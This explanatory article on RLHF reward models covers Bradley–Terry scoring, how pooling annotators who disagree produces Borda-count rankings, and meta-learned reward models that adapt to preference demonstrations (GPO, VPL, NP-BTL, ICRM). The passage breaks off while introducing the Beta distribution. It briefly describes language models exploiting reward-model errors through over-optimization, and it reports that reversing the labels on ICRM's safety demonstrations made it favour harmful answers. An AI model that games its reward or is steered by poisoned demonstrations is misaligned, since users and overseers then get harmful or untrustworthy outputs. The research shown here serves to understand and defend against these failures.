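# Reward models that adapt to preference examples at test time

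## Reward models, preference pairs and in-context learning

A reward model is a machine learning model that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It is used in place of human judgment during training, when the language model produces far more answers than people could read. Most reward models learn a single standard for good answers from a large collection of human choices and apply it to every answer. A newer kind is given a few examples of preferred and rejected answers along with the answer it has to score, and it scores by the standard those examples imply. Such a model could favour short answers for one user and thorough answers for another without being retrained.

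### How a reward model trains a language model

A language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its first round of training, on an enormous amount of text, makes it good at continuing documents but not at answering questions, so developers train it further. A standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. Developers first train the language model on sample questions and answers so that it responds like an assistant. They then collect people's judgments of competing answers and train a reward model on those judgments. In the final, reinforcement learning stage, the language model answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the language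 model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring answers more likely. This cycle repeats for thousands of batches or more.

In a video game, the score already supplies the reward, but the quality of an answer to a question is much harder to define. Bista (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that a good answer should be accurate, relevant and polite, brief in some settings and detailed in others, and honest about what is uncertain, and that nobody can write all of this down as a simple formula. A second model, the reward model, is therefore trained on examples of human judgment to do the scoring.

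A reward model is an imperfect replacement for human judgment, and training can exploit its errors. Over-optimization occurs when a language model's reward-model score keeps rising but its responses stop getting closer to what people want. To limit this, developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves further from its starting point in reinforcement learning.

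### Preference pairs

Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from a human annotator or from another language model given suitable instructions.

Some developers instead ask annotators to score each answer out of seven. But people use such scales differently, and Bista notes that comparing two answers is often easier and more reliable than giving either one an absolute score. Annotators can also produce many comparisons at once by ranking several answers. The InstructGPT team had them rank between four and nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking contained between 6 and 36 pairs. The label on a pair doesn't record how strong the preference was, so a narrow preference and an overwhelming one produce the same label.

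The labels are judgments that reflect the annotators' habits. Annotators may pick the longer answer because it looks more helpful, or the more confident answer even though it is wrong. They may also have different preferences, such as how much detail they want. In that case neither annotator has made a mistake, and checking the labels more carefully will not make them agree.

### From an answer to a score

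A classifier reward model is a language model whose last step outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. The main body of the network, or backbone, takes the prompt and the answer as one piece of text and computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, at each token. A small output layer, the head, then turns the hidden state into the single number.

Only the hidden state at the final token matters for the score. The backbone works from left to right, so the final position is the only one that can reflect the complete answer. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe discards the outputs at all earlier tokens, both in training and in use. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, write the calculation as

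r(x, y) = Wᵀh(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer, h is the last hidden state and W is the head's list of weights. The head multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results.

*OR Else* (2026) used a small reward model whose backbone was Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta with roughly a billion parameters and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The head was slightly more complex than the formula above, with one intermediate layer and about a million parameters. Training on 8,000 preference pairs changed only the head, though training usually changes the backbone too.

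The reward model returns a score for any single answer and does not sort answers into classes, so the word "classifier" can be misleading. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) nonetheless counts it as a discriminative classification model because it is trained to predict which of two answers the annotator preferred.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To train on preference pairs, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all use the Bradley–Terry model, which R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. In this model, every item has a hidden positive strength, and its probability of winning a comparison is its strength divided by the sum of the two items' strengths. For example, an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 with probability 3/4.

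Reward models use scores that may be negative, so the strength of an answer is the exponential of its score. With that substitution, the probability of preferring answer A to answer B becomes

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that A will win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give about 0.95.

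Now add 100 to both scores. The answers stand at 101.5 and 100.5, the difference is still 1, and the probability is still 0.73. Adding the same constant to both scores never changes anything, so a score of 1.5 is neither good nor bad until another answer to the same prompt stands next to it. (Doubling both scores is a different matter. The difference becomes 2 and the probability rises to 0.88.)

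The training loss for one preference pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label it should have predicted:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator chose A in the example, the loss is about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, to which the model assigned a probability of only 0.27, the loss is about 1.31. Equal scores produce a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and the loss approaches zero as the chosen answer's score rises further above the other's. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. For each pair, the size of the loss gradient with respect to the score difference is one minus the probability assigned to the chosen answer, so the model changes most when that probability is low and hardly at all when it is close to one. This procedure is logistic regression applied to differences between scores.

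This model of human choice is convenient but incomplete. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as a local approximation to a complicated process, useful mainly because it yields a simple loss. The formula contains the two answers and their scores but has no term for who is judging or what they care about, and this omission matters a great deal for adaptable reward models.

### Measuring a reward model

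The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the percentage of preference pairs in which it gives the chosen answer the higher score. Researchers normally measure this on pairs held out from training. Random scoring would get about 50%. The small reward model in *OR Else* reached 60–61% on the pairs it had trained on, where accuracy tends to be higher than on held-out pairs.

Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are, so a chosen answer that wins by 0.01 counts as much as one that wins by 5. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking calibration, which is whether the predicted probabilities match how often answers actually win. Among pairs where a well-calibrated model gives the favoured answer a 73% chance of winning, that answer should win about 73% of the time.

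A reward model's accuracy also depends on whose preferences the test labels reflect. If a model scores 90% on a set of preference pairs, swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on every pair lowers its accuracy to 10%, even though the model and the scores it gives each answer are unchanged.

A reward model can also be a generative judge, a language model that developers prompt to compare or grade answers in words (LLM-as-a-judge). Lambert reproduces a well-known prompt for such a judge from MT-Bench, a chatbot evaluation. The judge is supposed to compare answers impartially on grounds such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, without favouring an answer for its length or position, and then give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. Rewriting the prompt gives the judge a new standard, to the extent that the judge follows instructions. A classifier has no such instructions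 to rewrite, but it returns a number without first writing an explanation, which suits a training process that needs a score for every answer.

### In-context learning

Language models can also pick up a task from examples, without any instructions. A model given the text "bread → pain, milk → lait, cheese →" will probably continue with "fromage", although the text doesn't mention translation or French. If the examples are "bread → pan, milk → leche" instead, the same final word leads to "queso". The model's weights are the same in both cases, and only the input differs.

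In-context learning is a model's adjustment to a task from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. The term comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which studied it in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. The researchers typically supplied 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the model's input. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

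In the notation of *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), the input consists of n examples and a new query:

(x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), xₙ₊₁

A single rule g connects each x to its y. In the example above, g is "translate into French". The model has to produce g(xₙ₊₁), although the input contains no description of g.

In-context learning has limits that fine-tuning (further training of the weights) does not. The examples must fit into the input, and their effect disappears when they are removed, which is why *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes it as ephemeral. It is also unclear how much the model learns from the examples. It might work out a new task from them, or it might recognise a task that appeared many times in its training. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose a term that covers both possibilities.

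### Preference pairs as examples

An adaptable reward model applies the same idea to judgment. Each example in its input is a demonstration, made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. A group of N demonstrations forms the context set, written C. After the context set comes a new prompt with one answer to be scored. A short input might contain the following:

| Part of the input | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
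|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | Why do leaves turn red? | One sentence about pigments | Four paragraphs about pigments |
| Demonstration 2 | How do I boil an egg? | Two short steps | A full page with the history of the dish |
| Answer to score | What causes tides? | One answer, with no label | |

Hong and colleagues use this layout for variational in-context reward modeling (ICRM), their method for training a classifier reward model to use demonstrations. They put plain headings above the prompts and answers and include no instructions, so the reward model has to infer any preference, such as one for short answers, from the examples.

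The score now depends on the context set as well as on the prompt and the answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula carries over with one addition:

P(A over B, given C) = σ(r(x, A, C) − r(x, B, C))

To compare two answers about tides, called the target pair, the reward model processes the demonstrations twice, once with each answer at the end. The difference between the two scores gives the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. None of the demonstrations is about tides, so they offer no direct evidence about which answer is preferred. They can help only if the same standard explains all of the choices and the reward model applies it to the new subject.

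Inferring a standard of judgment from preference pairs is harder than inferring the task in the translation example. The pair "bread → pain" gives the complete correct output for one input, while a preference label shows only which of two answers was preferred, and those answers may differ in length, tone, accuracy and many other ways. Can a reward model still infer the standard from a few examples, as a language model infers a task?

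## Why a trained classifier reward model cannot adapt

A classifier reward model trained in the usual way cannot infer a new standard from examples. Its standard is fixed in its weights until someone retrains it, and is usually an average over people who disagree. Putting demonstrations before a prompt does not help a model that never learned to use them. These problems are separate, so fixing one may not fix the others. For example, training a reward model on one person's choices avoids averaging over different people, but the model still cannot adapt to anyone else's preferences.

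### A standard stored in the weights

The score of a static reward model, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. If a child and a physicist both ask what causes tides, the model ranks the same two answers in the same order for both people. Two answers are a conflicting pair if two standards rank them in opposite order, and no fixed scores can match both standards on such a pair.

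Hong and colleagues point out that once training has encoded a set of preferences in a reward model's weights, only more training can change them. A developer who wants a different standard has to collect preference pairs that reflect it, train the model on them and test the result. The old standard is lost unless the developer kept a copy of the earlier model. Retraining may be acceptable for a company that revises its guidelines twice a year, but not for a product whose million users each want something slightly different.

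### Averaging over people who disagree

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many annotators, who often disagree. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao et al., 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at about 65%, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B. Write d for the score difference r(A) − r(B). The average Bradley–Terry loss is

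L(d) = −0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

The loss has slope σ(d) − 0.6, so it is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. This makes the model perfectly calibrated for a randomly chosen user, but much worse at judging any particular user's preference, because it always scores A higher and is therefore wrong about the minority every time. Collecting more labels would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise.

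The same score difference would result if every user were nearly indifferent and picked A six times in ten. Pooled labels cannot distinguish this population from the first, which contains people with firm and opposite preferences.

Reinforcement learning can then magnify the gap. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives an idealized solution in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. A language model that initially gave A and B equally often would give A 60% of the time at β = 1. At β = 10, it would give A 98% of the time, and the 40% of users who prefer B would almost never see it.

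In *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*, Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024) simulated a similar conflict. Two equally common types of user compared numbers between 0 and 1. Both types preferred larger numbers up to 0.5, but above it one type's reward kept rising while the other's fell. A standard Bradley–Terry model learned a flat reward above 0.5, which matched neither type, and its accuracy was about 75%. No fixed score could have done better, because the two types disagree on half of all pairs, and on each of those a fixed score can match only one type.

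### The Borda count

With only two answers, the pooled model sides with the majority. With more answers, it may not. Suppose that 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives these scores, with A set to zero:

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average | Fitted score |
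|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

B comes first, although 60% of users prefer A. The fitted scores follow the order of the "Average" column, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that this holds in general. The paper uses the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity or instructions. It shows that pooled Bradley–Terry training scores one answer above another exactly when that answer has a higher Borda count, which is the average probability that annotators prefer an answer to the other answers.

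The proof is short. At the lowest point of the loss, changing any single score cannot improve the fit, which means that each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

BC(a) = average over other answers b of σ(r(a) − r(b))

An answer's predicted win rate rises with its score, so ranking answers by score must give the same order as ranking them by Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability, so it tends to choose compromises over answers that divide people. A developer may want that from a chatbot with a single personality. The usual complaint is that the Borda count favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

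It can also give a different winner when a near-duplicate answer is added. In the table, every user ranks C directly below B, so C could be a slightly worse paraphrase of B. Without C, A would win. Language models produce many near-duplicates, so the number of paraphrases in a training set can affect which answer scores highest. Annotators also have a reason to lie. If the 60% who like A falsely reported that they prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

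The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the reward model learns to score such information lower. If 80% of customers lose 1 unit of benefit from reading it and the other 20% gain 20 units, including it brings an average benefit of 3.2 units, yet answers that include it lose 80% of comparisons. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also found that pooled training does rank answers by average benefit if hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every answer.

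The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer. Real reward models use the same weights to score every answer, which can cause further ranking errors. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model with a linear head on fixed features can rank two answers in the wrong order even when every annotator agrees about them. Some developers replace split votes with the majority's label before training. The model then ranks answers by how many majority contests each one wins, which would put A first in the table, but this deletes the minority's choices from the data.

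Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, to test the effect of pooling. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They measured each model's accuracy on helpfulness pairs and how often it preferred a harmful answer to a safe one in response to jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help).

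| Training data | Accuracy on helpfulness | Preferred the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The pooled model was less accurate on helpfulness than the helpfulness model and much less safe than the harmlessness model. To address this, the researchers used a reward model that returns a range of scores for each answer. A wide range means annotators probably disagreed. In one version, judging answers by the bottom of their ranges cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4%. But such a model still cannot determine which side of a disagreement the current user is on.

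### One reward model per group

An obvious response is to divide annotators into groups and train a reward model for each. When the groups are known and stable, this avoids much of the averaging. It requires data labelled by group and a separate training run for each model, which Kobalczyk and colleagues consider prohibitively expensive in many settings. The number of groups also grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no differences in taste produce 1,024 combinations, and each additional split leaves fewer preference pairs for each model. (Methods that mix a few predefined objectives need fewer models, but someone still has to choose the objectives.)

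Even with unlimited money, a developer who trains a separate reward model for each group of users has to define the groups before training. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) argue in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that new annotators may have preferences unlike any in the training data, and that a person's own preferences can shift with experience. Suppose a developer has one reward model for people who like short answers and another for people who like thorough ones. A user who wants every claim hedged belongs to neither group, so switching between the two models will not help. The developer could gather data from similar users and train a third model, but would again face the cost and delay of retraining.

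### Adding demonstrations to a static model

A trained classifier reward model cannot adapt through in-context learning from demonstrations placed before the prompt, even though its backbone is a language model.

Hong and colleagues tried this with two publicly released classifier reward models, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and GRM, which had extra regularization of its hidden states during training to help it generalize. They gave both models the demonstrations used for ICRM, without further training, and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a reward-model benchmark covering chat, safety, code and math. With 64 demonstrations, the Bradley–Terry model's accuracy fell from 70.2% to 67.8%, and GRM's fell from 68.2% to 64.9%. A single demonstration lowered GRM's accuracy by two points. ICRM, which had been trained with demonstrations, improved as it received more of them.

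This is probably because the static models had learned to score a single prompt and answer. Their training loss didn't reward connecting a "chosen" label in one example to the answer at the end of the input, so the demonstrations were mostly unfamiliar extra text to them. But the test covered only two models, and the demonstrations illustrated the benchmark's own standard. Both models already followed that standard fairly well, so they had less to gain than they would from an unfamiliar one.

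Descriptions of people work little better. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested open reward models, mostly from 2023, on opinion-survey questions. Before each question, Elle added a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a certain group, or a survey answer revealing group membership. The added text had small effects on the models' scores, and most models matched the groups' real opinions better without it. On a separate test of stereotypes, the additions made two models more likely to reward stereotyped text and one less likely.

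However, Pitis and colleagues found that existing models benefit somewhat from context stated in words, even if they sometimes ignore or confuse it. Their dataset contains more than 20,000 examples, paired so that the preferred answer depends entirely on the context. One prompt is for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza, and the better essay for a reader who wants verified nutritional facts is different from the better one for a reader interested in the economics of the food industry. After training on such pairs, a reward model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 at judging answers in context. The classifier design therefore doesn't prevent a reward model from learning to use information about the standard, if its training makes that information necessary.

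### What static models do well

A fixed standard has practical advantages. The most obvious is that it takes less compute, because an adaptable model also has to process its demonstrations. Eight demonstrations of 500 tokens each add 4,000 tokens to the input. A system can process them once and reuse the result for many answers, but they still take up memory and room in the input, which Hong and colleagues capped at 16,384 tokens when training ICRM.

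A static model also gives the same prompt and answer the same score no matter who asks or when, so developers can compare results over time. An adaptable model's score can change with the choice of demonstrations, even when they all illustrate the same standard.

This stability makes auditing easier. Elle compared the scores of seven reward models with the survey answers of 60 demographic groups. The models differed in how closely they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups best, namely people from the American South and people with less formal education. These results hold for each model as long as its weights stay the same. An audit of an adaptable model with one context set may reveal little about its behaviour with another.

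Finally, a static model has no input meant for changing its standard. Users can add text to the prompt, but the experiments with biographies and group labels suggest that this controls the scores only weakly and unreliably. ICRM, which takes demonstrations as input, learned to prefer harmful answers when Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in its safety demonstrations. They recommend restricting access to such demonstrations and monitoring for misuse.

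## Inferring a person's preferences from a few comparisons

A reward model can learn to use demonstrations if it cannot predict its training labels without them. In 2023 and 2024, three research teams developed training methods based on this idea. The methods were basically the same, but each turned a person's choices into model input differently.

### Training on one person at a time

Ordinary reward-model training shuffles everyone's preference pairs together. The new recipe keeps each person's comparisons separate. A training step goes as follows:

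1. Pick a user, or a group of similar users, at random.
2. Split that user's comparisons at random into a context set and some target pairs.
3. Give the model the context set with its labels and the target pairs without theirs.
4. Compare the model's predictions with the hidden labels and adjust its weights.

The next step uses another user, and training continues this way across many users. For preference pairs, the loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, except that each score also depends on the context set C.

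Suppose that half the users want short answers and half want thorough ones. On pairs with one short and one thorough answer, a pooled model's average loss is at least 0.69. With a context set, the model can use a user's other choices to predict which answer they prefer, and the loss can fall toward zero. Training therefore rewards the model for inferring a user's standard from examples, which researchers call meta-learning. To adapt the model to a new user, the developer fills the context set with that person's comparisons, without changing the weights.

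Developers using this method need to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not who that person is or what they value. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* that these groupings are easy to record when annotators label comparisons in batches.

The method helps only when people's preferences differ. When Poddar and colleagues trained on a single type of user, their adaptable model was 77.2% accurate and an ordinary one was 77.0% accurate, so the context set made almost no difference.

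### Group Preference Optimization

*Group Preference Optimization* (GPO; Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) used this approach to predict answers to opinion surveys. GPO attaches a separate transformer (the type of neural network used in most language models) to an existing language model.

GPO feeds a survey question and one of its possible answers to a language model, then averages the model's internal representations of all the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text. It appends the group's preference for that answer, measured as the share of the group that chose it. Each example becomes a single token for the new transformer, however long the text was. For a target answer, where the preference is unknown, GPO appends a zero instead, and the transformer predicts the preference.

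Zhao and colleagues removed the standard transformer's positional encodings, which mark each token's place in a sequence, so the order of the examples has no effect. They also let each target use the context examples but not other targets. During training, they varied the number of context examples at random to prepare the model for groups with few or many known answers.

The surveys covered 22 US demographic groups and 14 countries. Zhao and colleagues trained GPO on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested it on the rest, with 15 or 20 examples from each new group. On average, GPO's alignment score, which measures the similarity between predicted and actual opinions, was 7.1% higher than that of the next-best method on the US surveys and 8.4% higher on the international ones.

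GPO's closest competitor on the US surveys was a language model fine-tuned to use examples in its prompt, which took about 4.7 times as long to train as GPO. Without the fine-tuning, adding examples to the prompt made the language model's predictions worse, much as demonstrations lowered the accuracy of static reward models.

The researchers also tested GPO on individuals, using 100 people from each of 15 surveys and 30 answers per person. Given 40% of the answers as context, GPO predicted the rest more accurately than the other methods across the 15 topics.

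These are good tests of adaptation because the groups were new to the model. But survey answers are usually a few words long, while a chatbot's answer may be several paragraphs. Zhao and colleagues left long answers to future work.

### Variational preference learning

Variational preference learning (VPL), developed by Poddar and colleagues, applies the recipe to preference pairs, including pairs of chatbot answers. It assumes that each user has a latent variable z, a list of numbers that represents their preferences. The model can't observe z directly, so it infers z from the user's choices.

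A language model first converts each prompt and answer into an embedding. For each comparison, an encoder network combines the embeddings of the two answers with the label. An attention layer then combines all the comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over z, with a mean and a variance for each number in z, so that the model can represent uncertainty about the user. The model draws a value of z from this distribution and joins it to the embedding of a new answer. Another small network turns the result into a score.

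Training maximizes a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

E[log P(chosen over rejected, given z)] − β · KL(q(z | C) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the model predicts the target labels well. The second term penalizes the distance between the encoder's distribution for this user, q(z | C), and a prior distribution p(z) shared by all users. This penalty discourages the encoder from fitting accidental details of a few comparisons, and β sets its strength.

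If β is too large, this penalty can make the model ignore z. Suppose z is a single number and p(z) is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder places users who like short answers around 2 and users who like thorough answers around −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL term is then about 2.3 for every user. On a conflicting pair, knowing the user's type can reduce the loss by at most 0.69. With β = 1 and one target pair per context set, the model would get a lower loss by giving every user the same distribution and ignoring z. This failure, called posterior collapse, turns VPL back into a pooled reward model.

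Poddar and colleagues set β, the weight on the penalty, to 0.0001 for a toy dataset about pets and to zero for their main language experiments. The results of the language experiments therefore cannot be due to the penalty, although it is central to the method's theory.

The main experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored chatbot answers on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. The researchers simulated users who each cared about only one of these qualities. When they simulated two types of user, one who cared about helpfulness and one who cared about honesty, they kept only the pairs of answers on which the two types disagreed.

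| Language model and users | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two types | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, two types | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| GPT-2, four types | 53.5% | 61.5% |

VPL's advantage over the pooled model depended on the labels in the context set. It persisted when Poddar and colleagues flipped a quarter of them at test time, but disappeared when they flipped half, which made the labels useless.

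However, the context examples always came from a fixed set of comparisons, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2. The researchers compare this to asking every new user questions from the same survey. An encoder could do well by learning which answers to those questions indicate a preference for honesty, but might then fail on comparisons collected from ordinary conversations.

A system can also use VPL's distribution over z to choose the questions whose answers would tell it most about the user. In simulated robot tasks, this gave the same performance with about half as many questions. The researchers also found that scores could have very different scales for different values of z, which makes reinforcement learning across many users harder. They therefore replaced an answer's raw score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to the alternatives. This is a Borda count for one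 person, so it does not average over people who disagree.

### NP-BTL

Kobalczyk and colleagues proposed a similar method, NP-BTL, that accepts any number of demonstrations. It combines the Bradley–Terry model (also known as Bradley–Terry–Luce) with neural processes, which are networks that learn to predict an unfamiliar function from a few of its known values. In NP-BTL, that function is a new user's reward function.

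In theory, the model should consider every preference z that the user might have and weight each by its probability given the context set:

P(A over B, given C) = ∫ P(A over B, given z) p(z | C) dz

Nobody knows the true p(z | C), so NP-BTL computes a single vector z from the context set and uses that instead:

z = h₂((1/N) Σⱼ h₁(chosenⱼ, rejectedⱼ))

r(x, y, C) = g(x, y, z)

NP-BTL trains the neural networks h₁, h₂ and g together. The network h₁ encodes each demonstration separately, including its prompt. NP-BTL then averages the N encodings, and h₂ converts the average into z. The network g uses z to score a new answer y to the prompt x, and the difference between two scores gives a probability in the usual way.

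In a simplified version, h₁ could subtract the length of the rejected answer from the length of the chosen one. Three demonstrations might give −180, −250 and +20 words, which average about −137. The network h₂ could turn this average into a preference for short answers, and g would then score long answers lower. Swapping all the labels would change the average to about +137 and reverse the inferred preference. The actual h₁ returns 256 numbers, and training determines what they represent.

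An average doesn't depend on order, so shuffling the demonstrations cannot change the scores. The average is also the same size for two demonstrations as for ten.

For chatbot answers, Kobalczyk and colleagues used a slightly different encoder. It starts with embeddings of 4,096 numbers from Llama 3 8B, combines information across demonstrations with an attention layer, and sums the results instead of averaging them. The final z has 256 numbers. Since a sum tends to grow with each demonstration, this version may be less reliable with many more demonstrations than the ten or fewer used in training.

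### Results for NP-BTL

The simplest test used the two types of simulated user who compare numbers between 0 and 1 and disagree on half of all pairs. The last column of the table shows the accuracy of an ideal model that knows both reward functions and only has to identify the user's type.

| Demonstrations | NP-BTL | Ideal model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.2% | 75% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 96.9% |
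| 5 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 10 | 97.2% | almost 100% |

The ideal model's accuracy after N random demonstrations is 1 − 0.25/2ᴺ. The simulated users never make mistakes, so only conflicting pairs reveal a user's type, and one is enough. The chance that the demonstrations include no conflicting pair is 1/2ᴺ. In that case the ideal model is right 75% of the time, and otherwise it is always right.

NP-BTL clearly learned to use the demonstrations, but it needed about ten to reach the accuracy an ideal model would reach with three. It needed more demonstrations partly because it did not make full use of the ones it had.

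For the second test, Kobalczyk and colleagues returned to UltraFeedback and simulated users who value either helpfulness or honesty. They again kept only pairs on which the two types disagree, about 29,000 of them for training. A pooled model averaged 50% across the two types, as any fixed score must on such pairs. NP-BTL's accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, and with ten it nearly matched two separate reward models, one trained for each type. Those models had an advantage because the researchers sorted their training data by each user's hidden type.

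Adding a third type of user, who valued truthfulness, gave similar results. The vectors for honesty and truthfulness were harder to tell apart, probably because the two qualities overlap. The researchers also simulated users who gave different weights to helpfulness and honesty. Accuracy improved with more demonstrations across the whole range of weights, so NP-BTL could handle both intermediate and extreme preferences.

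Still, these experiments are easier than real use. Every demonstration in the two-type test was a conflicting pair, and accuracy fell when Kobalczyk and colleagues mixed in pairs on which the users agreed. The test users also belonged to the same two types as the training users, so NP-BTL could succeed by recognising a user's type without inferring a new standard. This is less of a concern in the experiment with mixed preferences, but even there every preference blended qualities that the model had seen in training.

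### Compressing the examples or keeping the text

All three methods compress each example into an embedding. The main alternative is to put the full text of the demonstrations in the reward model's input.

Compression saves a great deal of computation. NP-BTL reduces 4,000 tokens of demonstrations to 256 numbers, which a system can reuse for every answer it scores for that user. With a text prompt, each new answer has to attend to all 4,000 tokens, even if the system has already processed them. The computation NP-BTL needs grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, whereas the computation attention needs grows faster than the length of the text. A text prompt must also fit in the language model's context window, which limited how many examples Zhao and colleagues could give the prompt-based methods.

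Another advantage of compression is that methods such as GPO and NP-BTL can ignore the order of the examples by design. A language model reads text from left to right, so reordering the same demonstrations can change the score.

Embedding and summarizing the examples loses detail. In NP-BTL's text experiments, the language model that produces the embeddings is not trained. If its embedding of an answer doesn't record whether the answer cites its sources, the encoder cannot learn that the user cares about citations. VPL and NP-BTL also summarize the user before they receive the new prompt, so the summary z has to contain everything that might matter later. A model given the full text can use whatever is relevant to the answer it is scoring. GPO falls in between, because each target can draw on every example separately, but only through its embedding.

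Researchers disagree about how serious this loss is. Poddar and colleagues reported that they could compress a user's preferences into a vector without making the reward model less accurate. A year later, two of them co-wrote *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes each user in words instead. A written summary also loses detail, but language models have been trained on far more text than vectors of this kind.

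### The encoders in later comparisons

The early encoders did badly as baselines in other researchers' work in 2026. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested VPL on UltraFeedback users with four different priorities. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, VPL and an ordinary pooled model were both about 57% accurate. VPL's posterior had collapsed at every value of β they tried, so the encoder gave essentially the same output for every user.

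Collapse doesn't fully explain VPL's poor results. With two types of user and a suitable β, most of the numbers in z varied between users, yet VPL scored 62.4% against 62.3% for the pooled model. A vector can therefore differ from user to user without helping to predict their preferences. Compression alone doesn't seem to be the cause either, since a modified encoder that Kim and Kim designed to prevent collapse reached 61.6% on the four-type task.

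In *Using Context Is Not Enough* by Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), both GPO and VPL stayed close to 50% on the two-type task, far below the roughly 75% in VPL's original paper. The new comparison used different language models and gave each method four examples instead of eight. Having fewer examples is unlikely to be the main cause, because a single conflicting pair should in principle identify the user's type on this task. The difference suggests that VPL's success depends heavily on the details of its training.

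Neither comparison included NP-BTL, so its only results on chatbot answers come from experiments by Kobalczyk and colleagues, which used simulated users and mostly conflicting pairs.

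## A reward model that outputs a Beta distribution

ICRM (Hong et al.) keeps the demonstrations as text instead of compressing them into a vector. It also replaces the single Bradley–Terry probability for a pair of answers with a distribution over that probability. The width of the distribution is meant to reflect how much evidence supports the prediction, but the loss function makes it depend mainly on the number of demonstrations.

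### The Beta distribution

A reward model can give answer A a 50% chance of beating answer B both when the demonstrations reveal nothing about the user and when they are strong evidence that the user is indifferent between the two.

The Beta distribution can separate these cases. It is a family of distributions over a number z between 0 and 1, with two positive parameters, α and β, and a density proportional to

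z^(α−1) · (1 − z)^(β−1)

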